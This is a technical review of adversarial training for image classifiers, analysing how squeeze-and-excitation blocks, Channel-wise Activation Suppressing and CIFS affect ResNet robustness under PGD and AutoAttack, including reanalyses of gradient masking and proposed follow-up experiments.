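According to *RobArch*, SE increased ResNet-50 from 25.56 to 27.73 million parameters, a rise of 2.17 million or 8.5%. This is too many for a reduction ratio of 4 as usually defined. ResNet-50 has four stages with 3, 4, 6 and 3 residual blocks, and the 3×3 convolutions in these stages output 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. With the cost formula of 2C²/r, the SE blocks should add

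(2/4) × (3 × 64² + 4 × 128² + 6 × 256² + 3 × 512²) = 628,736

parameters, less than a third of the reported number.

The SE blocks add the reported 2.17 million parameters if their hidden layer is a quarter as wide as the input of the whole residual block, rather than a quarter as wide as the output of the 3×3 convolution. In a bottleneck block, the input is usually four times as wide as the 3×3 convolution. Under this reading, the hidden layer in 12 of the 16 residual blocks has as many units as there are channels to reweight. The effective reduction ratio in those blocks is 1, so the SE block does not compress the channel averages.

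So the gain comes from a larger SE block than the label indicates, and some of it may be due to size alone. In the Fast-AT results of Peng and colleagues, ResNet-101 has 45 million parameters and beats ResNet-50 by 3.47 points at 4/255. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the parameter count, an 8.5% larger network should gain about half a point, roughly a quarter of SE's advantage. This estimate is crude because ResNet-101 is also deeper, but SE still shows a clear gain in the direct test at a fixed parameter count.

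### SE at a nearly fixed parameter count

Peng and colleagues also applied their changes to ResNet-50 cumulatively, again with Fast-AT. They first made the network deeper and narrower, then modified its first stage (the stem), then added SE and finally replaced ReLU with SiLU. For the step that added SE, the table gives means and, in brackets, standard deviations over nine values (three trainings, each evaluated three times).

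| Test | Before SE | After SE | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 25.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Clean, % | 58.00 (0.45) | 60.22 (0.28) | 2.22 |
| PGD-10, 2/255, % | 46.59 (0.52) | 48.95 (0.08) | 2.36 |
| PGD-10, 4/255, % | 34.90 (0.31) | 36.43 (0.17) | 1.53 |
| PGD-10, 8/255, % | 15.85 (0.28) | 16.43 (0.05) | 0.58 |

Even if we treat the nine values as only three independent ones, the gain at 4/255 is about seven standard errors, so noise between training runs can't explain it.

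The comparison is fairer than the small rise in parameters suggests, because *RobArch* narrowed every stage of the network to make room for the SE blocks. The published widths reproduce the total of 26.15 million parameters if each width is the number of channels per group in a convolution with two groups. On that basis, the SE blocks hold about 2.6 million parameters, a tenth of the network. The rest of the network shrank from about 25.9 to 23.5 million, yet robust accuracy still rose. The narrower network probably needed slightly less computation too, since SE blocks add very little.

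This is the best evidence so far that SE can help at matched capacity, though the gain differs in kind from the one in plain ResNet-50. In this network, the SE step raised the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack at 4/255 only from 60.2% to 60.5%, so nearly all of the robust gain came from higher clean accuracy. The gain also shrank as the attack budget grew, to 0.58 points at 8/255.

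### Why the AutoAttack gains do not isolate SE

Peng and colleagues report that their complete design gains 4 to 9 points on ImageNet under AutoAttack. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 34.96% to 44.14% for ResNet-50, from 39.78% to 46.26% for ResNet-101 and from 42.00% to 48.94% for WRN-101-2, a wide residual network. AutoAttack is a strong attack, and the networks went through standard multi-step adversarial training, so neither a weak attack nor single-step training explains the improvement.

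But every finished network combines all the changes. Under Fast-AT and PGD-10, the full sequence raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 9.06 points at 4/255, and SE contributed 1.53 of them, about a sixth. The new distribution of depth and width contributed 3.28 and SiLU 3.22. These shares could differ under multi-step training and AutoAttack, where SE's contribution could be larger, or negative and hidden by the other gains.

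There may be a fifth change. The improved ResNet-50 in *Robust Principles* and the small network in *RobArch* have the same clean accuracy (70.17%) and AutoAttack accuracy (44.14%) after standard training, but *RobArch* describes one more modification, removing the first normalization layer from each residual block. If both papers report the same trained network, its AutoAttack score is partly due to that removal.

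*RobArch* comes closer to isolating SE by testing an intermediate network that has the new depth, width and stem, plus SE, but still uses ReLU and keeps all its normalization layers. The team trained this network with the standard multi-step recipe and evaluated it with AutoAttack.

| Network, standard adversarial training | Clean, % | PGD-10, 4/255, % | AutoAttack, 4/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-50 | 63.87 | 39.66 | 34.96 |
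| New depth and width, new stem, SE | 68.88 | 45.67 | 41.44 |
| Finished network | 70.17 | 48.19 | 44.14 |

The table has no row for the same network just before SE was added, so the 6.48-point gain under AutoAttack can't be divided between SE and the earlier changes. The gain does make a large loss from SE less plausible. In *RobArch*, the earlier changes gained 4.43 points in total when trained with Fast-AT and tested with PGD-10. If SE had lowered this network's AutoAttack accuracy by 1.34 points, as it did for ResNet-50 in EasyRobust, the earlier changes would have had to gain 7.82 points. That is possible because the recipes differ, but it would be a surprisingly large increase over 4.43.

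### RegNetX and RegNetY

Peng and colleagues used Fast-AT to train two sizes each of RegNetX and RegNetY, the two series in the RegNet family of convolutional networks. They wanted to compare their own design with existing ones, but the experiment also compares networks with and without SE, because RegNetY differs from RegNetX in having SE blocks. The number in each network's name gives the computation for one image in billions of operations (GF).

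| Network | Parameters, millions | Clean, % | PGD-10, 4/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNetX-3.2GF | 15 | 57.26 | 33.85 |
| RegNetY-3.2GF (with SE) | 19 | 59.15 | 34.82 |
| RegNetX-8GF | 40 | 60.26 | 36.89 |
| RegNetY-8GF (with SE) | 39 | 63.61 | 40.15 |

At 8GF, the network with SE (RegNetY) is 3.26 points more accurate under attack than the one without it (RegNetX), with about the same computation and slightly fewer parameters. SE can't be the only difference between them, because adding SE blocks increases a network's parameter count. RegNetY-8GF's other layers must therefore be smaller or arranged differently.

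The arrangement of layers can affect accuracy by as much as the whole difference within this pair. When Peng and colleagues redistributed the depth and width of ResNet-50, with almost no change in its parameter count, accuracy at 4/255 rose by 3.28 points. The advantage of RegNetY-8GF could therefore come entirely from a better distribution of depth and width or entirely from SE, and we cannot tell which from this pair.

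In the smaller pair, the difference in parameter count could explain most of the gain. RegNetY-3.2GF scored only 0.97 points higher than its counterpart without SE at 4/255, and it has about a quarter more parameters. Within the RegNetX series, going from 15 to 40 million parameters added 3.04 points. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the parameter count, going from 15 to 19 million should add about 0.7 points, which leaves little for SE. At 8/255, the advantage was only 0.14 points. In both networks, about 59% of correctly classified images were still classified correctly under attack at 4/255.

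Both differences agree in direction with the ResNet-50 tests. Their sizes are weak evidence about the effect of SE, and one difference may be mostly due to capacity.

### How firm the EasyRobust loss is

Of these ImageNet results, only the 1.34-point loss in EasyRobust comes from a direct comparison of networks with and without SE under AutoAttack. The loss is also larger than the usual noise between training runs. If AutoAttack scores vary about as much as PGD-10 scores did for Peng and colleagues, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.4 points at most.

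A small test set can add more noise than training does. AutoAttack is slow, so ImageNet studies often run it on a subset of the validation images. *RobArch*, for example, used the 5,000 images that RobustBench provides. Suppose that on one image in six, only one of two networks is correct under attack. On 5,000 images, the difference in their accuracy then has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of images alone. If EasyRobust used a subset of this size, a loss of 1.34 points is a little over two standard errors.

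The similar loss for ResNet-101 makes chance less likely. The two comparisons aren't fully independent if they used the same images, but it would be an odd coincidence if separately trained networks both lost about the same amount. The loss is therefore probably real for these networks, and the conflict with Peng and colleagues' results needs an explanation.

### PGD against AutoAttack

The two ResNet-50 results, a gain of 2.05 points and a loss of 1.34, differ by 3.39 points. For the attack alone to explain this difference, switching from PGD-10 to AutoAttack would have to lower the SE network's accuracy by 3.39 points more than the plain network's. This could happen if SE masked gradients.

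The *RobArch* networks show no such pattern. Under standard training, accuracy at 4/255 was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 by 4.70 points for plain ResNet-50, 4.23 for the intermediate network with SE, and 4.05 for the finished network, which also has SE. Going from 10 to 100 PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 0.70 points for ResNet-50 and 0.42 for the finished network. SE could still mask gradients if the other changes offset the effect, but they would have to offset more than three points.

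The CIFAR-10 sweep gives cleaner evidence because SE was the only change. At r = 4, SE improved accuracy by 0.88 points under PGD-20 and 0.75 under AutoAttack. The stronger attack therefore reduced the benefit by only 0.13 points, far too little to explain a gain under PGD and a loss under AutoAttack on ImageNet.

The networks that lost so little accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack had multi-step training, while the SE gain on ImageNet comes from Fast-AT, a single-step method. Single-step training is more prone to masking because of catastrophic overfitting, and architecture strongly affects this risk. In *RobArch*, reducing the kernel of ResNet-50's first convolution from 7×7 to 5×5 left the network with 59.59% clean accuracy and 0.09% under PGD-10. But catastrophic overfitting of this kind shows up under PGD, and SE raised PGD accuracy at every budget. In the supplement to *Robust Principles*,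 Peng and colleagues also report no catastrophic overfitting in the training curves for their cumulative sequence. A milder form of masking, which PGD misses and AutoAttack exposes, is still possible.

### The reduction ratio

Peng and colleagues blame large values of r for the earlier losses on CIFAR, and the same explanation might apply to ImageNet. Their own ImageNet SE blocks have unusually wide hidden layers, with 64, 128, 256 or 512 units in most residual blocks, depending on the stage. The original SE design for ResNet-50, with r = 16 at the ends of the residual blocks, has hidden layers of 16, 32, 64 and 128 units. If EasyRobust used that design, its hidden layers had a quarter as many units as those of Peng and colleagues, although its blocks reweighted four times as many channels.

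The original design adds about 2.5 million parameters to ResNet-50 and Peng and colleagues' design adds 2.17 million, so the two networks would be nearly the same size. Any conflict between their results would come from how the block distributes its parameters, not from a large difference in capacity.

On CIFAR, r had only a small effect. Ordinary SE still helped at r = 16, and even at r = 64 it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by less than a point. To explain the 1.34-point loss on ImageNet, r would need to have a larger effect at a less extreme setting. It might well do so, because a network that must separate 1,000 classes may need finer control of its channels, but no published sweep of r on ImageNet shows whether this is true in the tests discussed here.

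The two designs differ in placement as well as in r. One applies its weights inside the branch, and the other applies them at its end. On CIFAR, Huang and colleagues found losses at both points, with the larger loss at the end. Comparing the two complete designs could therefore show that the block's design matters, but not whether r or placement was responsible.

### Single-step against multi-step training

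Fast-AT differs from the standard recipe in training length as well as the number of attack steps. Peng and colleagues trained for 15 epochs with Fast-AT and about 100 with the standard recipe. *RobArch* reports that plain ResNet-50 reached a clean accuracy of 56.09% with Fast-AT and 63.87% with the standard recipe. Its accuracy under PGD-10 at 4/255 was 30.43% with Fast-AT and 39.66% with the standard recipe.

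SE may make the network learn faster, which would give it an advantage after only 15 epochs that a plain network might erase with longer training. In the cumulative test, most of SE's robust gain followed from better clean accuracy, which faster learning would produce. Faster learning would explain a gain that shrinks or disappears under multi-step training, but a loss would need another cause, such as the SE network starting to overfit earlier.

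Peng and colleagues chose Fast-AT for its speed, and in *RobArch* they checked on three networks whether it ranks architectures in the same order as the standard recipe. It did, and the gains were similar in size. From plain ResNet-50 to the intermediate network, accuracy under PGD-10 rose by 6.18 points with Fast-AT and 6.01 with the standard recipe. From there to the finished network, it rose by 3.27 and 2.52 points. But each step combined several changes, so an error of one or two points in the measured effect of SE could go unnoticed.

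Other training settings can have effects as large as SE's. To choose the perturbation budget for Fast-AT, the team trained ResNet-50 with budgets of 2.5/255, 5/255 and 7.5/255. Its accuracy at 4/255 was 25.34%, 30.43% and 26.95% respectively, so a poorly chosen budget lowered accuracy by more than SE raised it. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* similarly finds on CIFAR-10 that adversarially trained models can be sensitive to settings that earlier work usually neglected, though it cautions that its findings may not carry over to other datasets.

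The surrounding network can matter just as much. With the dataset, training recipe and attack all fixed, replacing the ReLU inside the SE block with SiLU raised plain ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 by 0.99 points, but lowered it by 1.24 points in the improved network, which already used SiLU outside the block. Each figure probably comes from one training run, but a swing of more than two points is hard to attribute to noise.

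On balance, the attack is the least likely of the three explanations. Multi-step training alone is also doubtful, because the intermediate network in *RobArch* did so well with both SE and multi-step training. A difference in block design, perhaps one that matters only with certain training settings, fits the figures best. This conclusion relies partly on networks that changed more than SE, so one direct experiment could overturn it.

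### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The easiest test, which requires no training, is to run AutoAttack on the plain and SE versions of ResNet-50 that Peng and colleagues trained with Fast-AT. This would show whether SE still improves robustness under a stronger attack. If SE reduced robustness instead, the difference in attacks would be the main cause of the conflicting results.

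The intermediate *RobArch* network scores 41.44% under AutoAttack after standard training. One run of the same training on its predecessor, which lacks SE, would show what SE contributes under multi-step training at a nearly fixed parameter count. If the predecessor scored below 40%, for example, SE's contribution would be more than 1.44 points, but a small difference would need repeated runs to confirm.

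Separating all three explanations would require training three versions of ResNet-50: one without SE, one with the wide SE blocks of Peng and colleagues, and one with narrower blocks at r = 16 in the same position. Each version would be trained with both Fast-AT and standard training, then tested against both PGD-10 and AutoAttack. With three seeds per combination, that makes 18 training runs. If only the narrow blocks lowered accuracy under attack, r would be responsible. If both kinds of block raised it after Fast-AT and lowered it after standard training, whichever attack was used, the training recipe would be the cause. A slightly wider plain network with 27.7 million parameters would also show how much of any gain comes from size.

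Such a test takes a lot of compute, and research on newer channel modules often uses smaller images. Gonçalves and colleagues report the main results for their 2026 module on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images. Tiny ImageNet would be a practical place to try all 18 training runs first, but a result there would still need checking at full size, because the conflicting results are for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet.

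## Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS)

Unlike the SE block, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) was designed for adversarial training, based on measurements of how attacks affect channels. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) reported in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* that CAS raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 4 points under PGD-20 and up to 20 points under a CW attack. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aimed the attack at the module itself and found the network slightly easier to fool than one without CAS.

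### What attacks do to channels

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 (an older network without skip connections) on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. They averaged each of the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer over its positions, then compared these averages between clean test images and PGD-20 versions of the same images.

Their first observation was that, in networks without adversarial training, attacked images generally produced higher channel-wise activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap, mainly by lowering the activations of attacked images.

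The second observation is about how often each channel is active. For the images of one class, Bai and colleagues counted a channel as active when its average activation exceeded 1% of the largest average among the 512 channels. Clean images of a class activate some channels almost always and others rarely. Attacked images activate the rare channels more often and the common ones less often. Bai and colleagues regard the rare channels as redundant because they contribute little to recognizing the class but give a perturbation another route to the next layer.

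Adversarial training brought the frequency curves for clean and attacked images closer together but did not fully correct the problem. When the channels were sorted by how often clean images activated them, attacked images still activated many channels between about the 350th and the 500th. The general pattern persisted at thresholds of 0.5% and 5%. Bai and colleagues also saw it on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and in an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on 5,900 dog photographs from ImageNet.

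The evidence for uniformity consists of graphs, with no summary statistic and no repeated training runs. The threshold also complicates comparisons because it depends on the largest average. If the largest average is 10, a channel with an average of 0.15 counts as active, but if the largest average doubles, the same channel counts as inactive even though its own average is unchanged. Bai and colleagues therefore warn against comparing frequencies across networks. Their graph for a CAS network has far fewer active channels, which could mean that the module shrank the redundant channels or enlarged the strongest ones.

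### From class weights to channel multipliers

CAS estimates how much each channel matters to each class, then uses these estimates to rescale the channels. For a layer with K channels and a task with C classes, the module works as follows:

1. It averages each channel over its positions, which gives K numbers f₁ to f_K.
2. An auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer, computes a score for each class c as the sum over channels of f_k · M_kc. The learned weight M_kc expresses how strongly channel k counts for class c.
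3. The module selects one class. In training it takes the true label, and at test time it takes the class with the highest auxiliary score.
4. It multiplies every value in channel k by that class's weight M_kc and passes the result to the next layer.

The network and its S modules train together on a combined loss:

L = CE(final prediction, y) + (β/S) · Σ CE(prediction of module s, y)

CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the true label, and the sum runs over the modules. β weights the auxiliary predictions relative to the final one. Both terms use adversarial examples, which PGD generates by attacking this combined loss. With TRADES or MART, the auxiliary classifiers use their own version of that method's loss, again weighted by β.

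The formula allows the multiplier M_kc to exceed 1 or be negative, so the module can amplify a channel or reverse its sign, despite its name. At the end of ResNet-18, the module needs only 512 × 10 = 5,120 weights on CIFAR-10, about 0.05% of the network's parameters, so any gain is unlikely to come from added capacity.

### An example with a wrong auxiliary prediction

In this example with invented numbers, a module has three channels and two classes, cat and dog. Its weights are (1, 0.5, 0.1) for cat and (0.1, 0.5, 1) for dog, and the final layer predicts "cat" whenever the first channel is larger than the third. The table shows one cat image passing through the module at test time, first clean and then under two attacks.

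| Image | Channel averages | Cat score | Dog score | Class selected | Averages after the module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3, 2, 1 | 4.10 | 2.30 | Cat | 3, 1, 0.1 |
| Weaker attack | 2.2, 2, 2 | 3.40 | 3.22 | Cat | 2.2, 1, 0.2 |
| Stronger attack | 2, 2, 2.2 | 3.22 | 3.40 | Dog | 0.2, 1, 2.2 |

Under the weaker attack, the first channel leads the third by 0.2 before the module and by 2.0 after it, so CAS makes the correct answer much clearer. Under the stronger attack, the auxiliary classifier picks the wrong class. The module then suppresses the channel that indicates a cat, and the deficit grows from 0.2 to 2.0, which leaves the final layer almost no chance of correcting the mistake.

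During training, the module instead uses the true label, so the same image's averages under the stronger attack become 2, 1 and 0.22, which resemble those of an easily classified cat image. Even averages of 1, 2 and 5 would become 1, 1 and 0.5, and the final layer would still predict "cat". The multipliers therefore reveal the label during training. A final layer can lower its loss by learning to recognize which class's multipliers the module applied. At test time, it would then repeat the auxiliary classifier's choice, whether or not that choice was correct.

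### How CAS differs from an SE block

SE blocks and CAS both start from the channel averages. An SE block computes weights directly from them, so each image gets its own set, and a small change in the averages changes the weights only slightly. CAS has one set of multipliers per class, which makes ten sets on CIFAR-10. Two images with the same predicted class get identical multipliers, and a tiny change in the averages that flips the predicted class replaces the whole set.

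This switch also affects attacks. An attacker can follow the gradient through an SE block's weights, but the choice of the highest-scoring class in CAS has no useful gradient. If the attack uses only the loss on the final output, the multipliers are effectively fixed, and the gradient doesn't show how to change the selected class. To get that information, the attacker must include the auxiliary classifier's loss.

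An SE block also has no loss of its own and behaves the same way in training and testing. CAS uses the label in the forward pass during training, which creates the mismatch in the example. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* (2022) keeps the auxiliary classifier but scales each position in each channel by a separate factor.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

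For their main tests, Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They attacked CAS networks through the combined loss, so the attacks received a signal from the auxiliary classifier. The table gives both the best and the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10 because adversarially trained networks often overfit, with robust test accuracy peaking partway through training and then falling.

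| Training and checkpoint | PGD-20, plain, % | PGD-20, CAS, % | CW, plain, % | CW, CAS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AT, best | 52.01 | 54.40 | 50.97 | 62.72 |
| Standard AT, last | 46.50 | 48.88 | 48.97 | 53.33 |
| TRADES, best | 53.05 | 57.20 | 50.46 | 67.77 |
| TRADES, last | 52.80 | 55.99 | 50.90 | 67.17 |
| MART, best | 54.92 | 58.21 | 50.31 | 69.91 |
| MART, last | 52.67 | 54.37 | 49.44 | 63.16 |

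CAS also raised clean accuracy in all six comparisons, by 2 to 7 points. Under PGD-20, the gains ranged from 1.7 to 4.2 points, well above the usual variation between training runs.

On SVHN, the choice of checkpoint matters more. With standard adversarial training, CAS raised PGD-20 accuracy by 9.43 points at the last checkpoint (42.55% to 51.98%) but by only 1.71 at the best one (53.07% to 54.78%). Most of the larger gain therefore reflects the plain network's overfitting. On CIFAR-10, both networks lost about 5.5 points after their peak, so CAS did not reduce overfitting there.

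The gain from CAS also varied with the network. On WideResNet-34-10, with two modules and β = 2, accuracy under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint rose by 2.53 points with standard adversarial training, 1.01 with TRADES and 0.68 with MART. VGG16, with three modules and β = 3, gained 6.99 points with standard adversarial training, but its clean accuracy rose by 11.93 points. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack remained at 60%, so the whole robust gain came from higher clean accuracy.

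The CW figures may overstate robustness. The best MART network with CAS had an accuracy of 69.91% under CW but 64.23% under single-step FGSM. An iterative attack that does worse than a single-step one is probably failing. Bai and colleagues attribute the CW gains to larger margins between classes, which make margin-based attacks less likely to succeed. That may be true, but PGD-20 found adversarial examples for many of the images on which CW failed.

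Their own AutoAttack results are consistent with this. At the best checkpoint, CAS raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.82 points with standard adversarial training, 0.12 with TRADES and 1.39 with MART, compared with 12 to 20 points under CW. Bai and colleagues take these gains as confirmation that the improvement is real. All three are positive, but the gain with TRADES is well within the noise of a single run.

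The black-box results show a similar discrepancy. NAttack searches for adversarial examples by querying the network's output. With at most 20,000 queries for each of 1,000 images, it left the plain network with 45.05% accuracy and the CAS network with 83.32%. PGD-20 reduced the same CAS network to 48.88%, so NAttack missed adversarial examples for about a third of the images. NAttack was slightly stronger than PGD-20 against the plain network.

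Bai and colleagues offer two further checks against gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 48.88% at a perturbation size of 8/255 to 16.64% at 16/255 and 2.48% at 32/255, as expected when an attack works. The network also kept 53.20% accuracy under a gradient-averaging attack that had reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all to 16.72%. Neither check rules out gradient masking, because an attack can succeed with large perturbations and still miss many adversarial examples with small ones, and the averaging attack was weaker against CAS than ordinary PGD-20.

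### Ablations on multiplication, position and loss weight

To test whether the rescaling matters, Bai and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier and its loss but removed the multiplication. They also moved the module among ResNet-18's four stages, which they call blocks. They trained all these networks with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean, % | PGD-20, % | CW, % |
|---|---|---|---|
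| No CAS | 84.27 | 46.50 | 48.97 |
| Block 4, auxiliary classifier only | 83.42 | 44.20 | 46.27 |
| Block 4, full CAS | 86.79 | 48.88 | 53.33 |
| Block 3, full CAS | 83.05 | 47.84 | 48.19 |
| Block 2, full CAS | 71.89 | 40.26 | 46.46 |
| Blocks 3 and 4, full CAS | 83.77 | 48.27 | 54.62 |

The auxiliary classifier alone lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.30 points, and adding the multiplication raised it by 4.68. So the gain depends on the multiplication, but suppressing redundant channels may not be the cause, because the multiplication also introduces the switch between classes, which can mislead attacks. A useful control would give each class a fixed set of random multipliers. If that network scored as well as CAS, the gain would have little to do with the importance of individual channels.

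The module's position in the network had a large effect. Bai and colleagues expected it to do worse in early layers because their channels carry less information about the class, which makes the importance estimates unreliable. In block 2, the module reduced clean accuracy by 12 points. In block 3, it improved accuracy under PGD-20 and slightly reduced it under CW.

To test the loss weight β, they trained networks with the module in block 4 and β between 0 and 20. Accuracy generally rose with β under all three attacks, most of all under CW. CAS appears to mislead CW the most, so this trend reflects the size of the margins more than robustness.

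### The objection of Yan and colleagues

Yan and colleagues object that there is no evidence that the channels CAS suppresses are the ones it targets. Bai and colleagues' graphs sort channels by how often clean images activate them, which does not show whether a channel counts for or against the correct class. Yan and colleagues instead sorted the channels of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by their weights in the final layer. They found that attacked images still over-activated around 150 channels that count against the correct class. But they published no such graph for a CAS network, so it remains unclear whether CAS suppresses the right channels.

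Yan and colleagues' evidence that CAS fails is its accuracy under a better attack. Bai and colleagues attacked the combined loss with the same β as in training, while Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose how to weight the parts of the loss and also attack one module alone. The table gives Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 at the last epoch, with two CAS modules and a budget of 8/255.

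| Network and target of the attack | PGD-20, % | CW, % | PGD-100, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 46.62 | 45.95 | 44.72 |
| CAS, final output only | 88.45 | 88.52 | 88.24 |
| CAS, combined loss with β = 2 | 49.76 | 54.94 | 50.62 |
| CAS, both modules | 47.06 | 48.31 | 46.55 |
| CAS, later module only | 87.87 | 87.79 | 87.72 |
| CAS, earlier module only | 45.29 | 44.18 | 43.22 |

With the combined loss at β = 2, CAS gained 3.14 points under PGD-20 and 8.99 under CW, much as Bai and colleagues had reported. Its clean accuracy of 86.73% was also almost identical to their 86.79%. Yan and colleagues therefore seem to have reproduced the module faithfully, and their different conclusion comes from the attack. When the attack targeted only the earlier module, CAS lost 1.33 points under PGD-20, 1.77 under CW and 1.50 under PGD-100.

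Two patterns in the table are clear signs of gradient masking. The CAS network was more accurate under attacks that targeted only its final output than on clean images, where its accuracy was 86.73%. And with the combined loss, PGD was less effective with 100 steps than with 20.

Training with true labels could explain why the earlier module is the weak point. The earlier module classifies features that no label has altered, while the later module and the final layer receive features already multiplied by the true class's weights. If they learn to infer the class from those weights, an attack that changes the earlier module's prediction can also change the network's final prediction. Bai and colleagues note that a module deep in the network makes predictions very similar to the final layer's. Yan and colleagues found a closer match in their module, CIFS, which weights channels by their relevance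 to the most likely classes. In a version that used only the most likely class, the module and the final output both had 47.24% accuracy under an attack on the module.

CAS also did worse than the plain network on other datasets. At the last epoch, it was 2.06 points worse under PGD-100 on SVHN and 1.48 points worse on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On CIFAR-10, the gap under PGD-100 widens to 3.78 points when best epochs are compared. Yan and colleagues chose the worst attack setting for the test set as a whole, and choosing the worst setting for each image could only lower the CAS figures further.

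Bai and colleagues had partly anticipated such an attack. When they targeted the module alone with PGD-20, its predictions were 47.99% accurate, compared with 46.50% for the plain network. They also used Margin Decomposition, an attack designed for networks with unbalanced gradients. CAS was 49.56% accurate when this attack targeted the combined loss and 46.27% when it targeted the module, compared with 43.35% for the plain network. These results fit the small gain that Yan and colleagues found when they attacked both modules. But Bai and colleagues don't report an attack on the earlier of two modules alone, the only setting in the table that turns the gain under PGD into a loss of accuracy.

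*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* was revised in January 2022, after the objection appeared. The revised abstract still claims that CAS improves existing defences, but it does not mention the objection. The thesis *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (November 2022) repeats the objection in the same words. CAS remains a point of comparison, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for it with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART.

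## Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS)

Yan and colleagues showed that an attack on CAS's auxiliary classifiers defeats it, then built their own module, Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS). Like CAS, CIFS rescales channels according to an auxiliary prediction, but it uses the two most likely classes instead of one and never multiplies a channel by a negative number. At the end of training, CIFS raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100 by about 4 points, even when the attack targeted the module. At the best checkpoint, the gain was only 0.3 points, and a larger network did worse with CIFS than without it.

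### Channels that count for or against a class

Yan and colleagues define a channel's relevance to a class by a small experiment. Add the same number δ to every position in the channel and see how fast the logit of the class (its raw output score) changes:

g = ∂(logit of the class) / ∂δ, at δ = 0

This equals the logit's gradient summed over all positions in the channel. A channel is positively relevant (PR) if g is above zero and negatively relevant (NR) otherwise. The same channel can be PR for one class and NR for another.

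In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-18, a channel's relevance can be found without computing gradients. The network averages each channel over its positions, multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the logit. Raising every position in a channel by δ raises its average by δ and the logit by δ times the weight, so the channel's relevance is its weight, which is the same for every image.

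The team used this to examine ResNet-18 networks with and without adversarial training. They sorted the 512 channels by their weights for one class, then plotted each channel's average activation on clean images of that class and on PGD-20 versions of those images. Without adversarial training, clean images mainly activated PR channels while attacked images amplified NR ones, and accuracy under attack was 0%. Adversarial training brought the two curves much closer together and raised that accuracy to 46.6%, but attacked images still over-activated about 150 NR channels between the 350th and the 512th.

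They divided the averages by the largest one before plotting. If they did this separately for clean and attacked images, an attack that only weakened the strongest channel would appear to raise all the others. The graphs are therefore better evidence of relative activations than of absolute ones.

Robustness also varied between classes. Under PGD-20, the adversarially trained network classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. For automobiles, the channels with the largest weights also tended to have the largest activations. For cats, the most active channels ranked between 26th and 125th by weight, so they supported the class but were not the most relevant to it. Yan and colleagues hypothesized that suppressing NR channels and scaling the rest by their relevance would make the network more robust.

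Comparing two classes gives only weak evidence for the second part of this hypothesis. Cats look like dogs, which could explain both observations. Channels that respond to both animals would be very active on cat images without being the best evidence for a cat, and an attacker would need only a small change to the image to switch the prediction from one class to the other.

### From a probe's prediction to a mask

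CIFS computes its channel multipliers, which together form the mask, in three steps:

1. A probe, which is a small auxiliary classifier, computes a logit for each class from the layer's channels.
2. The module selects the k classes with the highest logits and computes each channel's relevance to the sum of those logits. In training, the true label replaces the top class.
3. A fixed function turns each relevance g_i into a non-negative multiplier m_i, and the module multiplies every value in channel i by m_i.

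Yan and colleagues tried three functions for the last step:

sigmoid: m_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·g_i)), with α = 10

softplus: m_i = (1/α) · ln(1 + exp(α·g_i)), with α = 5

softmax: m_i = exp(g_i/T) / Σ_j exp(g_j/T), with T = 1

The table shows the multipliers for a layer with five channels and invented relevances.

| Relevance | Sigmoid | Softplus | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.80 |
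| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The sigmoid removes clearly NR channels and leaves clearly PR ones unchanged. Softplus also removes NR channels, but it multiplies PR channels roughly by their relevance.

With softmax, by contrast, the ratio between two multipliers depends only on the difference between their relevances. Adding 5 to every relevance would make all five channels PR but leave the softmax mask unchanged. The boundary between PR and NR channels, which motivated the module, therefore has no effect on the mask in the version the team used for its main experiments. Softmax multipliers also sum to 1, so they average 0.002 across 512 channels, and the rest of the network has to compensate for much smaller values.

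Using a probe instead of the gradient of the network's final logits avoids nested gradients, because a probe contains no other modules. The final logits depend on the mask, and if the mask came from a gradient through the later layers, training would have to differentiate that gradient, which takes second derivatives. With two modules, the earlier one's gradient would pass through the later one's mask, itself computed from a gradient, so training would need third derivatives. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training less stable.

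If the probe is a single linear layer, the relevance of a channel is the sum of its weights for the selected classes. With k = 2 and ten classes, there are 45 possible pairs of classes, so the probe can produce only 45 different masks. Like CAS, it switches abruptly between them.

CIFS uses k of at least 2 because a successful attack usually leaves the true class near the top of the model's predictions. On a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18, PGD-20 cut accuracy to 46.62%, but the true class was among the top two for 71.71% of images and among the top three for 81.60%. A mask based on two classes is therefore more likely to keep the channels needed to predict the true class.

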